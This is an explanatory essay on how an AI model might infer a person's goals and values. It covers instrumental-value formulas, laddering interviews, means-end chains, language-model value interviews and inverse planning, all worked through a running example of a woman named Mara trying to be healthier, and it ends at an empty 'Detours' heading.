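P(x|o) is the probability that Mara herself would assign to x if she took the walk, and ¬ means "not". The first bracket is the expected value with the walk, and the second is the expected value without it. If the absence of x has a value of zero, the expression reduces to the value of x times the change in its probability.

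Suppose the daily walk costs Mara 3 points in time and effort, good health is worth 100, and she believes the walk would raise her chance of good health from 0.5 to 0.6. The walk is then worth

−3 + 100 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 7.

If it also lowers the chance of a family evening, worth 40 points, from 0.9 to 0.8, the total becomes

7 + 40 × (0.8 − 0.9) = 3.

She should still take the walk, though she has much less to gain. If she were already so active that the walk made no difference to her health, its value would be −7. Subtracting the case without the walk keeps its value from including health she would have had anyway. De Font-Reaulx contrasts this with value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that computes the total value of a state. By that method, being vaccinated would have the same value for someone already immune to flu as for someone who wasn't, because both would have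 the same chance of staying well.

The formula can also assign the wrong credit when two things occur together without one causing the other. Suppose 70 per cent of daily walkers are in good health, compared with 50 per cent of other people, partly because healthy people find it easier to walk. From those figures, the formula would credit the walk with 20 points, although taking it up would gain Mara only 10. De Font-Reaulx therefore proposes replacing o with do(o), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation that represents intervening to make the walk happen without changing its causes. He would also replace the ordinary conditional probabilities with the probability that x would occur if o were to occur.

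These corrections do not prevent every kind of double counting. Suppose Mara wants to be fit only so that she can go on a hiking holiday with her daughter. The holiday is worth 50 points and being fit raises its chance from 0.2 to 0.8, so being fit is worth 30. If the walk raises her chance of being fit from 0.3 to 0.5, it gains 0.2 × 30 = 6 points through fitness. It also raises the chance of the holiday by 0.12, which is worth 0.12 × 50 = 6 points. Adding the two gives 12, but this counts the same benefit twice, because the walk helps the holiday only through fitness. Applying the formula to both being fit and not being fit also double counts, because it gives values of 30 and −30, a difference of 60, when the correct difference is 30.

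De Font-Reaulx's appendix does not discuss this problem. The simplest fix is to add up only the intrinsic values of the outcomes that the walk affects. Fitness then adds nothing, since Mara wants it only for the holiday, and the holiday's 6 points are counted once. Keeney similarly advises engineers to score their options on fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, and to leave out means objectives, because including them would count the same benefit twice.

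Goals that are part of other goals need similar care, to avoid counting them twice. If the 100 points for good health already include climbing the stairs easily, climbing the stairs cannot also be listed as a separate item. The formula does not prevent this mistake, because Impact measures causal effects and has no term for one goal being part of another. Someone has to decide what good health includes before doing the calculation.

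### Predicting values that a person has never shown

De Font-Reaulx argues that the formula could let an AI system work out what people value in situations they have never faced. People care about far more than they ever get a chance to show. For example, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. An assistant that learned only from behaviour would have no record of this value, or of what anyone thinks about a technology that does not exist yet.

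His next premise is that people value most of these outcomes because of their effects on more basic things. He cites neuroscience research that explains motivation as the calculation of expected value, and he points to people's skill at predicting each other. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health.

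The argument also requires that an AI system can learn a person's basic values and beliefs from the values she shows. In De Font-Reaulx's example, someone who sees a woman called Miriam get a flu shot can infer that she values being vaccinated, and therefore that she values not having the flu. Someone who already knows that Miriam wants to avoid the flu and that she believes the vaccine helps can predict that she will get the shot. If the system can also tell how she would expect a new outcome to affect her basic values, it can use the formula to work out that outcome's value to her.

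The scorpion example is a weak test of the argument because almost nobody wants a scorpion in the bedroom, so a system could get the answer right from what people generally want, without knowing this person's reasons. De Font-Reaulx accepts that statistical methods work well in some areas, such as recommending music, but argues that they fail when a choice depends on someone's personal circumstances or has no precedent. To show that reasoning from values does better, he would need cases where it correctly predicts that a person differs from the average.

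A promotion that came with evening phone calls could be such a case for Mara. Most people would probably like the extra money. Suppose the money is worth 15 points to her and the calls would lower the chance of a family evening from 0.9 to 0.4. The promotion is then worth 15 − 40 × 0.5 = −5, and the assistant should predict that she would turn it down. If family evenings were worth only 20 points instead of 40, the promotion would be worth +5. An error in a basic value therefore affects every prediction that depends on it.

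It is easy to misread what someone wants from what they do. De Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may think the can holds tuna. Knowing that Ben hates anchovies would suggest a mistake, but the system would also have to learn that he hates them. The argument makes it plausible that a few well-understood values could support many predictions, but it doesn't show how a system could come to understand those values.

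### False beliefs, rival ends and cherished means

Because the formula uses the person's own probabilities, it can predict that they value something useless. Suppose Mara believes a juice cleanse would raise her chance of good health from 0.5 to 0.6, and the hunger and expense would take away 5 points. The formula gives the cleanse a value of 5 based on her beliefs, but its value is −5 if it does nothing for her health. De Font-Reaulx raises this problem with the example of someone who smokes only because they wrongly believe that smoking hardly affects their health. He asks whether an AI system should help that person smoke, but leaves the question open.

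The objection does not make the formula worse at predicting what people will value. But it shows that an assistant needs to do the calculation once with Mara's beliefs, to understand why she wants the cleanse, and again with accurate ones, to see whether it would serve her. When the results differ, the assistant has a good reason to tell her what the evidence is, because ordering the juice or refusing to without telling her would leave her with the false belief.

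A deeper difficulty is that Mara may not be able to measure all her goals in the same points. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, and he can give no further reason for hating pain. His reasons end in one place, while Mara's may end in several, including health, family and friendship.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a pair of options a "preferential gap" if a person neither prefers one to the other nor values them equally. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A small improvement to one option should break an exact tie, but someone deciding whether to emigrate could still be undecided after an offer of another ten pounds a month.

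Without its effect on family evenings, the walk was worth 7 points. If Mara can say only that a family evening is worth between 20 and 80 points, the walk is worth anywhere from 5 points down to −1, breaking even when an evening is worth 70. An assistant that used one number from the middle of the range would make the walk look like a good idea and hide the doubt. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to keep the doubt visible, such as giving utilities as intervals or scoring each value separately. Mara might also find it easier to set a limit than to put a number on an evening. She could say that she wants to be home for dinner at least four evenings a week and will take whatever exercise fits around that.

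A gap weakens the formula, but the network is still useful. The assistant could still work out that evening walks threaten family dinners and lunchtime walks don't. For many of Mara's choices, it will be enough to find an option that serves both goals, without deciding how much family dinners matter compared with a healthy heart.

People can also come to value a means for its own sake. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, in *A structural model of intrinsic motivation*, call this means–ends fusion, where a person experiences an activity and its goal as one thing. They propose that fusion is more likely when the activity and goal have often occurred together, when the activity is linked to that specific goal, when the two seem similar, and when the reward comes quickly. For example, Mara may have joined the gym to get fit but now go because Thursday is gym night.

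The formula allows for this, since r(o) can rise from zero, but the person drawing the network has to notice the change. Miriam's vaccination would lose all its value if she became immune. An assistant that treated Mara's gym visits the same way would expect her to stop going once she was fit, and could be wrong. *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2019) criticises the long tradition in social science of sharply separating means from ends and treating the connection between them as essentially arbitrary.

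Fusion describes how an activity feels to someone, whereas a constitutive link concerns what an end consists of. *The Structure of Intrinsic Motivation* gives the example of an employee so absorbed in earning a bonus that the work probably feels like an end in itself, though nobody would say that the work is part of the money. Mara might likewise feel that going to the gym and being healthy are the same thing, but still agree on reflection that she could be healthy without the gym.

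The feeling still matters for planning. *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains* explores a lack of intrinsic motivation as one reason people abandon New Year's resolutions. A walk Mara enjoys may do more for her health than a better exercise she gives up in February.

### Losing the "because"

In economics, a utility function represents a preference ranking with numbers. It can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but De Font-Reaulx objects that it cannot show that she values the vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. If she learned that this year's vaccine didn't work, someone who knew her reason would expect her to lose interest in it, while someone who had only the two numbers would have no grounds for changing either. He thinks inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, can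 similarly lead to the wrong conclusion that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself.

A decision theorist could reply that the problem is how the utilities were assigned. If utilities attach only to final outcomes, such as having the flu or not, and a separate model represents Miriam's beliefs about vaccines, then the value of the vaccination follows from the two together and changes when her beliefs do. De Font-Reaulx largely agrees. He points out that an existing version of decision theory can represent these relations, and that some forms of reinforcement learning already contain models of cause and effect. So his objection applies to utilities separated from any account of what leads to what, and it gives no reason to stop representing values with numbers.

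Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that preferences are basic. In the mathematical sense, a preference is only an ordering of two options. It could represent a tendency to choose one of them, liking it more, or a considered judgment that it is better, but none of these explains what makes it better. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, so a system that starts from preferences leaves out what produced them. When a new option appears, the system has little basis for ranking it, because the old ordering carries no information about which features mattered.

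Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages. Mara would first evaluate a seven o'clock gym class separately as exercise, as time with her friend and as a threat to dinner. She would then weigh these judgments against each other as far as she could, possibly leaving some comparisons unsettled, and choose based on the resulting ordering. The researchers intend this to describe how people decide, but they allow that habit often replaces the whole process.

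Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise two objections to building Mara's reasons into a utility function as weighted features for health, friendship and family. Weights assume that she can always trade one value against another, they say, and some evaluative concepts are too complicated to be features that a system simply observes. For example, to judge whether an action was helpful, someone has to work out what the person being helped was trying to do and whether the action helped her do it.

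They say their paper surveys the problem without aiming to settle it, and they accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-offs. An assistant can choose the quickest route to Mara's gym from her preferences alone, but it needs to know more if she skips the class one Thursday and goes for a walk instead. The choice shows only that she preferred the walk that evening. Mara will probably be back at the gym next week if her friend was away, but she may not be if her knee hurt, and then the assistant should also reconsider any plan that involves running.

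## Asking people why

The quickest way to find out why Mara skipped the gym is to ask her. In an interview method called laddering, the interviewer starts from something concrete that a person prefers, asks why it matters, then asks why that answer matters, and continues until the person has no further reason to give. Dennis Hinkle developed laddering in a 1965 dissertation that built on the psychologist George Kelly's theory that people make sense of the world through two-sided distinctions, such as friendly versus cold. Hinkle wanted to find the broader distinctions behind the narrow ones.

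Jonathan Gutman brought the idea into marketing. His means-end chain model of 1982 links a product's attributes to their consequences for the buyer, and those consequences to the buyer's values. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, then set out how to run the interviews and combine the answers. They give this ladder from a woman in a study of salty snacks:

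flavoured chip → strong taste → eat less → don't get fat → better figure → self-esteem

The first two steps are attributes of the chip, the next three are consequences for her, and self-esteem is the value. The ladder records what she believes, so it doesn't show whether she actually eats fewer chips when they taste stronger. Someone helping her lose weight needs to know that, but an advertiser doesn't.

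### From a preference to a value

Laddering starts with a comparison, because asking "what do you value?" might only get an answer like "health" or "family". The interviewer could name three ways for Mara to exercise, such as the gym with her friend, a workout video at home and a run in the park, and ask how two of them are alike and different from the third. If she says she would do the video and the run alone, the interviewer asks her to name both ends of the distinction ("alone" and "with a friend"), then which end she prefers, and then why. She might say that she and her friend talk between exercises, that they would lose touch otherwise, and that the friendship matters to her. A second distinction, between a gym near home and one across town, could lead her to mention getting back in time for dinner, and then her family.

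When researchers asked people to compare fast-food restaurants, the answers were about hamburgers versus chicken, and further questions brought out nothing more personal. The researchers then asked for the same comparisons with an occasion in mind, such as lunch on the way home from shopping with small children. Mara would probably also find it easier to talk about last Thursday after work than about exercise in general.

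People often have no ready answer to "why". One remedy is negative laddering, in which the interviewer asks why the person doesn't do the opposite, or what would go wrong without the thing they prefer. One of Reynolds and Gutman's example respondents always buys wine coolers, a light alcoholic drink, in 12-ounce bottles, just "out of habit". Asked why not 16 ounces, the respondent quickly explains that the bigger bottle gets warm before it is empty, that throwing the rest away wastes money, and that they are in charge of the family budget.

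The most useful question Mara's assistant asks could be why she doesn't go running. Her knee may well be the first thing she mentions, whereas she has no reason to mention it if the assistant asks why she goes to the gym.

For sensitive subjects, Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking how other people might feel, or coming back to the subject later. They also describe a technique they consider more dangerous, in which the interviewer confesses something personal, usually made up, to put the person at ease. An AI system that made up a confession would be deceiving someone while asking for their honest reasons.

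A full interview typically takes 60 to 75 minutes. About three-quarters of people produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot get beyond one.

### Turning many ladders into one map

Market researchers want to know how a whole group thinks, so they combine the ladders into a hierarchical value map. This is a diagram with concrete answers at the bottom, values at the top, and lines for the links that people mention most often.

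The researchers first code the answers by grouping those with much the same meaning. Reynolds and Gutman put "not too drunk" and "not too tired" under avoiding the negatives of alcohol. If the codes are too narrow, few people will share a link, and if they are too broad, the map loses its meaning.

The next step is to count how often each answer leads to each of the others. A direct link joins neighbouring answers in a ladder, while an indirect link has at least one other answer in between. The counts go into a table called an implication matrix. Suppose twelve people give one ladder each:

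- Five say: walk more → more energy → do better at work.
- Five say: go to the gym → more energy → play with the children.
- Two say: walk more → sleep better → do better at work.

In the matrix for these invented ladders, the first number in each cell counts direct links and the second counts indirect ones.

| | More energy | Sleep better | Do better at work | Play with the children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
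| Walk more | 5 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 |
| Go to the gym | 5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 5 |
| More energy | – | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Sleep better | 0 / 0 | – | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The researchers draw only links that reach a minimum count, called the cutoff, to keep the map readable. With a cutoff of four, four lines remain, which cover 20 of the 24 direct links. Walking and the gym both lead up to energy, and energy leads up to work and to the children.

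The finished map has a path from walking, through energy, to playing with the children that none of the twelve people described. This is visible in the matrix, where the cell for walking and children contains two zeros, but not in the map. The map also omits the two people who walk to sleep better.

Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that a chain on the map may not match any one person's ladder. In their worked example, a path runs from "crisp" up to "self-esteem", although no respondent's ladder contains both. They therefore advise analysts to check the indirect links when judging how strong a chain is. Choosing the cutoff also takes a good deal of judgment. Reynolds and Gutman usually try values from three to five for a sample of 50 to 60 people. In *Means-End Chain Theory*, a review of 157 articles, Borgardt (2020) reports that researchers often choose the cutoff based on experience and the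 purpose of the study.

An advertiser addressing thousands of people can accept a chain that is roughly right for the group, whereas Mara's assistant is helping only her. A map of other people's reasons could suggest what to ask her about, but the assistant has to learn her own reasons from her.

### Why students wanted to lose weight

The study of this kind closest to "be healthier" is Pieters, Baumgartner and Allen (1995), *A means-end chain approach to consumer goal structures*, which is about losing weight. It surveyed 51 marketing students at an American university, 32 women and 19 men, whether or not they wanted to lose weight. The students wrote up to four reasons for losing weight. For each reason, they explained why it mattered, and then why that mattered, in a row of three boxes joined by arrows.

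The students mentioned about seven goals each, and three judges sorted these into 12 categories. Pieters and colleagues scored each goal on three measures, including abstractness and centrality. Abstractness is the share of a goal's links in which it is the end rather than the means. Social acceptance, for example, was the end in 24 direct links and the means in 8, so its abstractness is 24 / (24 + 8) = 0.75. Centrality is the share of all links in the matrix that involve the goal.

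| Goal | Abstractness | Centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Getting slimmer | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Health | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Physical appearance (looking good for oneself) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Social appearance (being attractive to others) | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Self-esteem | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Confidence | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Long life | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Happiness | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Self-esteem was the most central goal, followed by the two kinds of appearance. Happiness and long life were at the top of the hierarchy, but few links involved them. With a cutoff of four, the map kept 17 of the 132 possible links, which covered 72 per cent of the connections the students had made. Pieters and colleagues saw four main lines of reasoning in the map. One ran from health through physical condition to a long and happy life, and another was about avoiding the drawbacks of being overweight. The other two started from appearance,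 one leading to acceptance by other people and the other to self-esteem, confidence and achievement.

Health looks surprisingly concrete in these results, where it was a means to something else in 84 per cent of its links. This is partly because of how the score works. The only thing below a student's first answer was losing weight, which the matrix left out, so a goal that students tended to name first was bound to score low. But the students did go on to say what they wanted health for, and Mara could probably do the same. Her reasons may be quite different from those of a group of marketing students. The study also can't show how many people who ask to be healthier are thinking of their weight, because it started from weight.

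Pieters and colleagues also tested whether the links between goals carry information that a plain list of goals would miss. They asked the students how important and relevant losing weight was to them. Five goals accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the answers, and four links accounted for 38 per cent. Adding the links to the goals improved the prediction, but adding the goals to the links did not. This fits the idea that it matters why someone wants to look good, not only that they do. But the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors from 49 possible links and only 12 possible goals. In a sample of 51 people, some of the links' advantage could be luck.

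### Finding reasons or making them up

In several of Reynolds and Gutman's example interviews, the respondent at some point can't think of an answer. One says there is no particular reason for liking the bubbles in a wine cooler. The interviewer stays silent, and the respondent then says the bubbles make it crisp and refreshing. A few questions later, the respondent is describing the drink as a reward for finishing a chore. We can't tell from the transcript whether the silence gave the respondent time to notice a real reason or enough pressure to invent one.

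Reynolds and Gutman describe a statistical technique for finding which considerations best predict a person's preferences among brands. They report that people are "not particularly good" at identifying these considerations themselves, and conclude that researchers should be suspicious of surveys in which people rate their own reasons. Laddering also relies on what people say about themselves, so it deserves some of the same suspicion.

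The interview may also partly determine the order of the reasons. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, point out that someone who is repeatedly asked "why is that important to you?" has to name something that counts as higher. In a single ladder, people can't say that two goals serve each other. Yet in the weight-loss data, Van Rekom and Wierenga found that students had linked physical appearance and self-esteem almost equally often in each direction. There was also a loop between self-esteem, confidence and achievement.

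To test this, van Rekom and Wierenga asked about both directions. They interviewed 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer and picked the 11 goals that came up most often as ends. In a questionnaire, 136 other students then marked, for every pair of goals, whether the first led to the second and, separately, whether the second led to the first. On average, a student who accepted a link in one direction had about 3.3 times the odds of accepting the reverse. Among the 126 students whose answers allowed an estimate, 70 leaned towards two-way links and 45 leaned against them. The overall tendency was too strong to put down to chance, even after allowing for how many links each student had ticked for each goal. A second study, of employees at a software company, pointed the same way.

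These results count against arranging goals in a strict order from means to ends, but they don't show that people confuse the two. Exercise may help Mara sleep, and sleep may also give her the energy to exercise, so she can report both links without being confused. She could still say which of the two she wants for the sake of the other, or that she wants both for themselves, but the questionnaire didn't ask.

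A goal's height on the map was also a poor guide to its importance. Across about ten goals, the students' importance ratings correlated strongly with centrality (0.74) but hardly at all with level (−0.09). Van Rekom and Wierenga suggest that an interviewer may reach a person's most central goal and then move away from it by continuing to ask why. If so, Mara's assistant should give more weight to a reason that keeps coming up from different starting points than to the last one she gives.

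Van Rekom and Wierenga still recommend laddering. They argue that it gets people to state what seems too obvious to mention, including motives they had not been aware of. Its defenders can also point out that it takes more than one form. In soft laddering, an interviewer follows the person's natural speech, as Reynolds and Gutman do. In hard laddering, the person fills in a fixed form, as the weight-loss students did. Borgardt found that 52 per cent of the articles in her review used soft laddering, 19 per cent hard laddering and 16 per cent both.

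Borgardt describes hard laddering as less biased, while van Rekom and Wierenga think it is the version that forces answers upward most strongly. Both can be right, because a form removes the interviewer's influence, but its three boxes joined by arrows encourage people to produce three reasons. Neither version can show that a reason existed before the question, so the assistant would still have to compare Mara's answers with what she does, such as whether she goes to the gym when her friend is away.

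### Knowing when to stop, and getting back down

Ralph Keeney asks "why is that important?" for a different purpose: to separate fundamental objectives, the ones he told engineers to score, from means objectives. An objective is a means if the answer names something else it helps achieve, and fundamental if the person can say only that it is one of the basic reasons for caring about the decision. For Mara, "go to the gym twice a week" would be a means objective, and "keep up with my daughter on the stairs" might be a fundamental one.

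An objective is fundamental only for a particular decision. Mara could add that keeping up with her daughter makes her happy, but that would not help her choose between swimming and walking, so for that decision the assistant can stop asking why at her objective about the stairs. A laddering interviewer would keep asking until they reached the value, which makes sense for writing an advertisement, but Keeney needs objectives that people can use to compare options.

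The assistant can't simply reverse the questions to make a plan, whichever answer they stop at. If someone asked the woman in the snack study how she could improve her self-esteem, she would be unlikely to suggest flavoured chips. "Why" starts from one thing she already does, but the possible answers to "how" include everything she might do, even things she has never thought of. Her ladder also doesn't show whether other routes would work better. Pieters and colleagues proposed a second round of questions for moving down the ladder, such as "How are you planning to accomplish this?", but left it to later research. Even with those questions, the assistant would learn only what Mara believes works.

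### Interviews with a language model

Soft laddering takes a human interviewer about an hour per person, but a language model can hold such conversations with many people at once. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation, to find out which values should guide a chatbot's answers. Each participant chose one of three divisive questions that someone might put to a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion who asks what to do, another from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and the third from someone asking about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

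Many people answer such questions with slogans. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to know what lay behind the slogans, so their interviewer, GPT-4, asked what a person pays attention to when making a choice. If someone offered a rule or a slogan, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protects. If that failed, it could ask about a time when the person had lived by the value, or about someone they admired for it. These prompts resemble the ones human interviewers use when a respondent gets stuck, but they lead people to describe how they choose instead of giving the justification that "why" invites.

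GPT-4 wrote the result up as a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. "Value" has a narrower meaning here than in laddering. It covers only considerations that the person sees as part of living well, not those that are merely useful. For example, if someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend checks that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, only the quietness belongs on a card.

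The format separates values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues show three different cards that could all be called honesty. One is about doubts over one's own claims, another about phrasing that the listener could misunderstand, and the third about whether one's words feel true to oneself. Mara's "health" could also cover different values. One card might list moments when she can join in with her daughter without holding back, and another might list signs that her body is ageing well, so a plan that suited one card might do little for the other.

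About 97 per cent of participants ended up with a card, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". People who started with ideological statements were as likely as the others to feel that the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. These results count in favour of the interviews, but GPT-4 wrote the cards, and approving a well-written summary is easier than producing one. As the coffee experiments showed, people can accept a suggested meaning that they would not have come up with, so approval alone doesn't prove that a card describes how someone chooses. A better test would be whether the card predicts the person's later choices.

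### The moral graph

To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues asked which values were wiser, because a vote would have favoured the most popular ones. One value counts as wiser than another in a given situation if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance the other against something it had left out.

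GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the person had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards for that situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, they used PageRank, an algorithm originally designed for ranking web pages. Support accumulates along the arrows, so a value gains more when the value it was judged wiser than is itself well supported.

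Participants took a median of 15 minutes. About 89 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought their own value was placed fairly on the graph. In the abortion scenario, the researchers also examined 60 conversations with people who had had or considered an abortion. The value those people expressed most often, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgments came in, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can bring out expertise without anyone naming the experts beforehand, though the evidence is limited to one value in one scenario.

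The judgments of wisdom are the weakest part of the evidence. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories that made each change look like a gain in wisdom, then asked participants whether it was one. Their agreement may partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. The researchers acknowledge that the model's biases could affect this step, and suggest replacing the stories with real ones from users' conversations.

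When shown a value, participants picked it about as often if it had come from another scenario (38.3 per cent) as if it had come from their own (38.2 per cent). The researchers see this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations. It could also mean that some cards are general enough to suit almost any situation, which would weaken the claim that they give detailed guidance.

Mara's assistant could use the interview without the graph. Even if most Americans thought it wiser to accept one's limits than to try to keep up with one's children, that would not make accepting her limits Mara's aim.

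### Thick models of value

The same three researchers and many others have since made a broader case for giving values this kind of structure. Their paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), calls the approach thick models of value. Such a model restricts what can count as a value without deciding which values people should hold, much as a grammar restricts what counts as a sentence without deciding what anyone says. One possible restriction, also used for the values cards, is that a value must be part of living well. Another is that a new value should improve on an old one by correcting a mistake or omission in it.

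Edelman and colleagues contrast this with two common ways of telling an AI system what people want. One is a ranking of preferences, which leaves out people's reasons and can mix considered aims with addictions or passing fads. The other is plain text. An instruction such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, and a system may interpret it differently each time.

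They apply the idea to a request much like Mara's. They suggest that when a user mentions "healthy living", an assistant should find out which aspects of health the user cares about. The user might value vitality and joy in physical activity but have little interest in improving test results. This is what they hope such an assistant would do, and they did not test one. They describe the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations, and say it is an open question whether values gathered this way can reliably guide an AI agent in ways that users would endorse.

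They also warn that, in a long conversation, it becomes hard to tell what a user wanted from what the user accepted when the system suggested it. Their warning is about plain text, but a values card drafted by a model has the same problem. Better structure can keep slogans off the card, but it can't show whether the remaining ideas came from the user or the model.

A card would also leave out much of what an assistant needs to make a plan. Mara wants lower blood pressure, a gym that opens early and a knee that doesn't hurt mostly for the sake of other things, so they would not count as values. Her goal hierarchy still needs to include them, along with what each one is for. If her card lists moments when she can join in with her daughter, the assistant can use it to reject a plan that fills every Saturday with solo training, but it also has to know about her knee to choose between swimming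 and cycling.

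## Inferring goals and subgoals from behaviour

If Mara says she goes to the gym to get fit, the assistant can compare her answer with what she does. Her behaviour may also reveal goals she never thought to mention. The usual method for finding them is inverse planning, which works backwards from someone's actions to the goals that would make those actions sensible. The observer needs a list of possible goals and an assumption about how people choose actions, and then applies Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal is.

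### From a choice to a goal

Nobody acts sensibly all the time, so researchers commonly assume that people usually pick the better action and sometimes pick a worse one. The softmax rule turns this assumption into a probability:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β × Q_g(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q_g(s, a′))

The left-hand side is the probability that someone with goal g takes action a in state s. Q_g(s, a) is how well she can expect to do, after subtracting costs, if she takes that action and then carries on towards the goal. exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and the sum runs over every action a′ she could take, so the probabilities add up to 1. β describes how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action.

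Suppose the assistant sees regular gym visits in Mara's calendar and thinks it 70 per cent likely that she goes for exercise and 30 per cent likely that she goes for company. Then her friend is away one Thursday, and Mara skips the gym. If she goes for exercise, the visit is still worth more to her than staying at home. Put the difference at 1.4 points and β at 1, and the rule gives her a 0.2 probability of skipping. If she goes for company, staying at home is worth more, say by 2.2 points, and the probability of skipping is 0.9. The probability that she goes for company becomes

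(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66.

If she had gone alone, it would have fallen to about 0.05.

The size of the change depends on β. If the assistant assumed that Mara chooses more reliably, with β = 2, the skipped visit would raise the probability of company to 0.88. At β = 0, the probability would stay at 0.3, because her choices would be random and give no evidence about her goals.

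The result also depends on which explanations the assistant considers. Mara may go for both reasons, or her knee may have hurt that Thursday. A second skipped visit would raise the probability that she goes for company to 0.90 if the two absences were independent. But a sore knee could explain both, in which case the assistant would be counting one cause twice.

An observer can multiply these probabilities across a series of actions and can infer a person's beliefs together with her goal. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) formalises this approach. If Mara drives to the gym and turns round in the car park, she probably wanted to go in and has just found out that it is shut. An observer who ignored her beliefs might wrongly infer that the car park was her goal.

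Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, applies the same calculation to whole reward functions. A reward function can represent someone who wants several things to different degrees, as Mara does, but there are far more reward functions to consider than named goals.

### People who plan in routines

Once Mara decides to drive to the gym, she does most of the rest out of habit, without weighing up every turn of the steering wheel. Researchers call a multi-step routine like this an option. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option by a policy, an initiation function and a termination function. For "drive to the gym", the policy determines how Mara drives there, the initiation function where she can start (anywhere she has her car), and the termination function when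 the routine ends.

An observer who ignores routines can infer the wrong goal. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who chooses between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be quicker, but the person never considers it. An observer who assumed the person had compared every possible journey might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

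Cundy and Filan's model applies the softmax rule to options, and treats a single action as an option that lasts one step. The observer sees the actions but not the options behind them, and so has to add up every sequence of options that could have produced those actions:

P(θ | T) ∝ P(θ) × Σᵢ P(T | Oᵢ) × P(Oᵢ | θ)

Here θ is a reward function, T is the observed series of states and actions, and Oᵢ is one possible sequence of options. P(Oᵢ | θ) is the probability that someone with that reward function would choose those options, and P(T | Oᵢ) is the probability that those options would produce T. ∝ means "is proportional to".

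Suppose Mara drives from her office to the gym by way of her own street, which takes ten minutes longer than the main road. She may only want to get to the gym, or she may want to check on the house, and the assistant initially gives each explanation a probability of 50 per cent. If she chose every turn separately, the probability of her taking the long route might be 0.05 under the first explanation and 0.6 under the second. After seeing her take it, the assistant would then put the probability that she was checking on the house at 92 per cent.

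But Mara may have combined two familiar routines, "drive home" and "drive from home to the gym". Suppose the probability of her producing the route by choosing turn by turn is now 0.03 under the first explanation and 0.25 under the second, and that the two routines add 0.42 and 0.40 respectively. The totals are then 0.45 and 0.65, and the probability that she was checking on the house falls to 59 per cent. Most of the apparent evidence for a second goal came from assuming that she had planned the journey from scratch.

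Cundy and Filan tested their method on a simulated taxi driver who collects and delivers passengers on a grid of 25 squares. The driver normally lost one point for entering a square, but up to five squares carried no penalty, and the algorithm had to infer which ones. The driver had useful but imperfect routines, like someone who reaches a passenger by first driving to a familiar place next door. When the algorithm was given these routines, it continued to assign a high probability to the true reward function as the number of journeys grew, while standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigned it a lower and lower probability.

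In a harder version, the algorithm did not know the routines and had only a list of plausible ones. There were about 6.7 million candidates, yet after five journeys it gave the true reward function a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method. However, the simulated driver planned exactly as the hierarchical algorithm assumed, so the experiment shows how badly the standard method can fail if people plan in routines, but not whether people plan that way.

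Cundy and Filan inferred players' goals from records of Wikispeedia, a game in which people try to get from one Wikipedia article to another in as few clicks as possible. They gave their model routines for reaching commonly visited pages, such as those on the United States and Europe. The model fitted the data best with around 150 routines, which they thought a reasonable number of topics for a player to know well. After seeing a player's first few clicks, the model had to choose between the real target and a random page that was equally far away. Adding routines raised its average accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

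The improvement is modest, and an earlier method that used hand-picked features of the articles still did better. Cundy and Filan also left out games in which the player used the back button, so their data probably contain fewer changes of mind than real play.

### Detours

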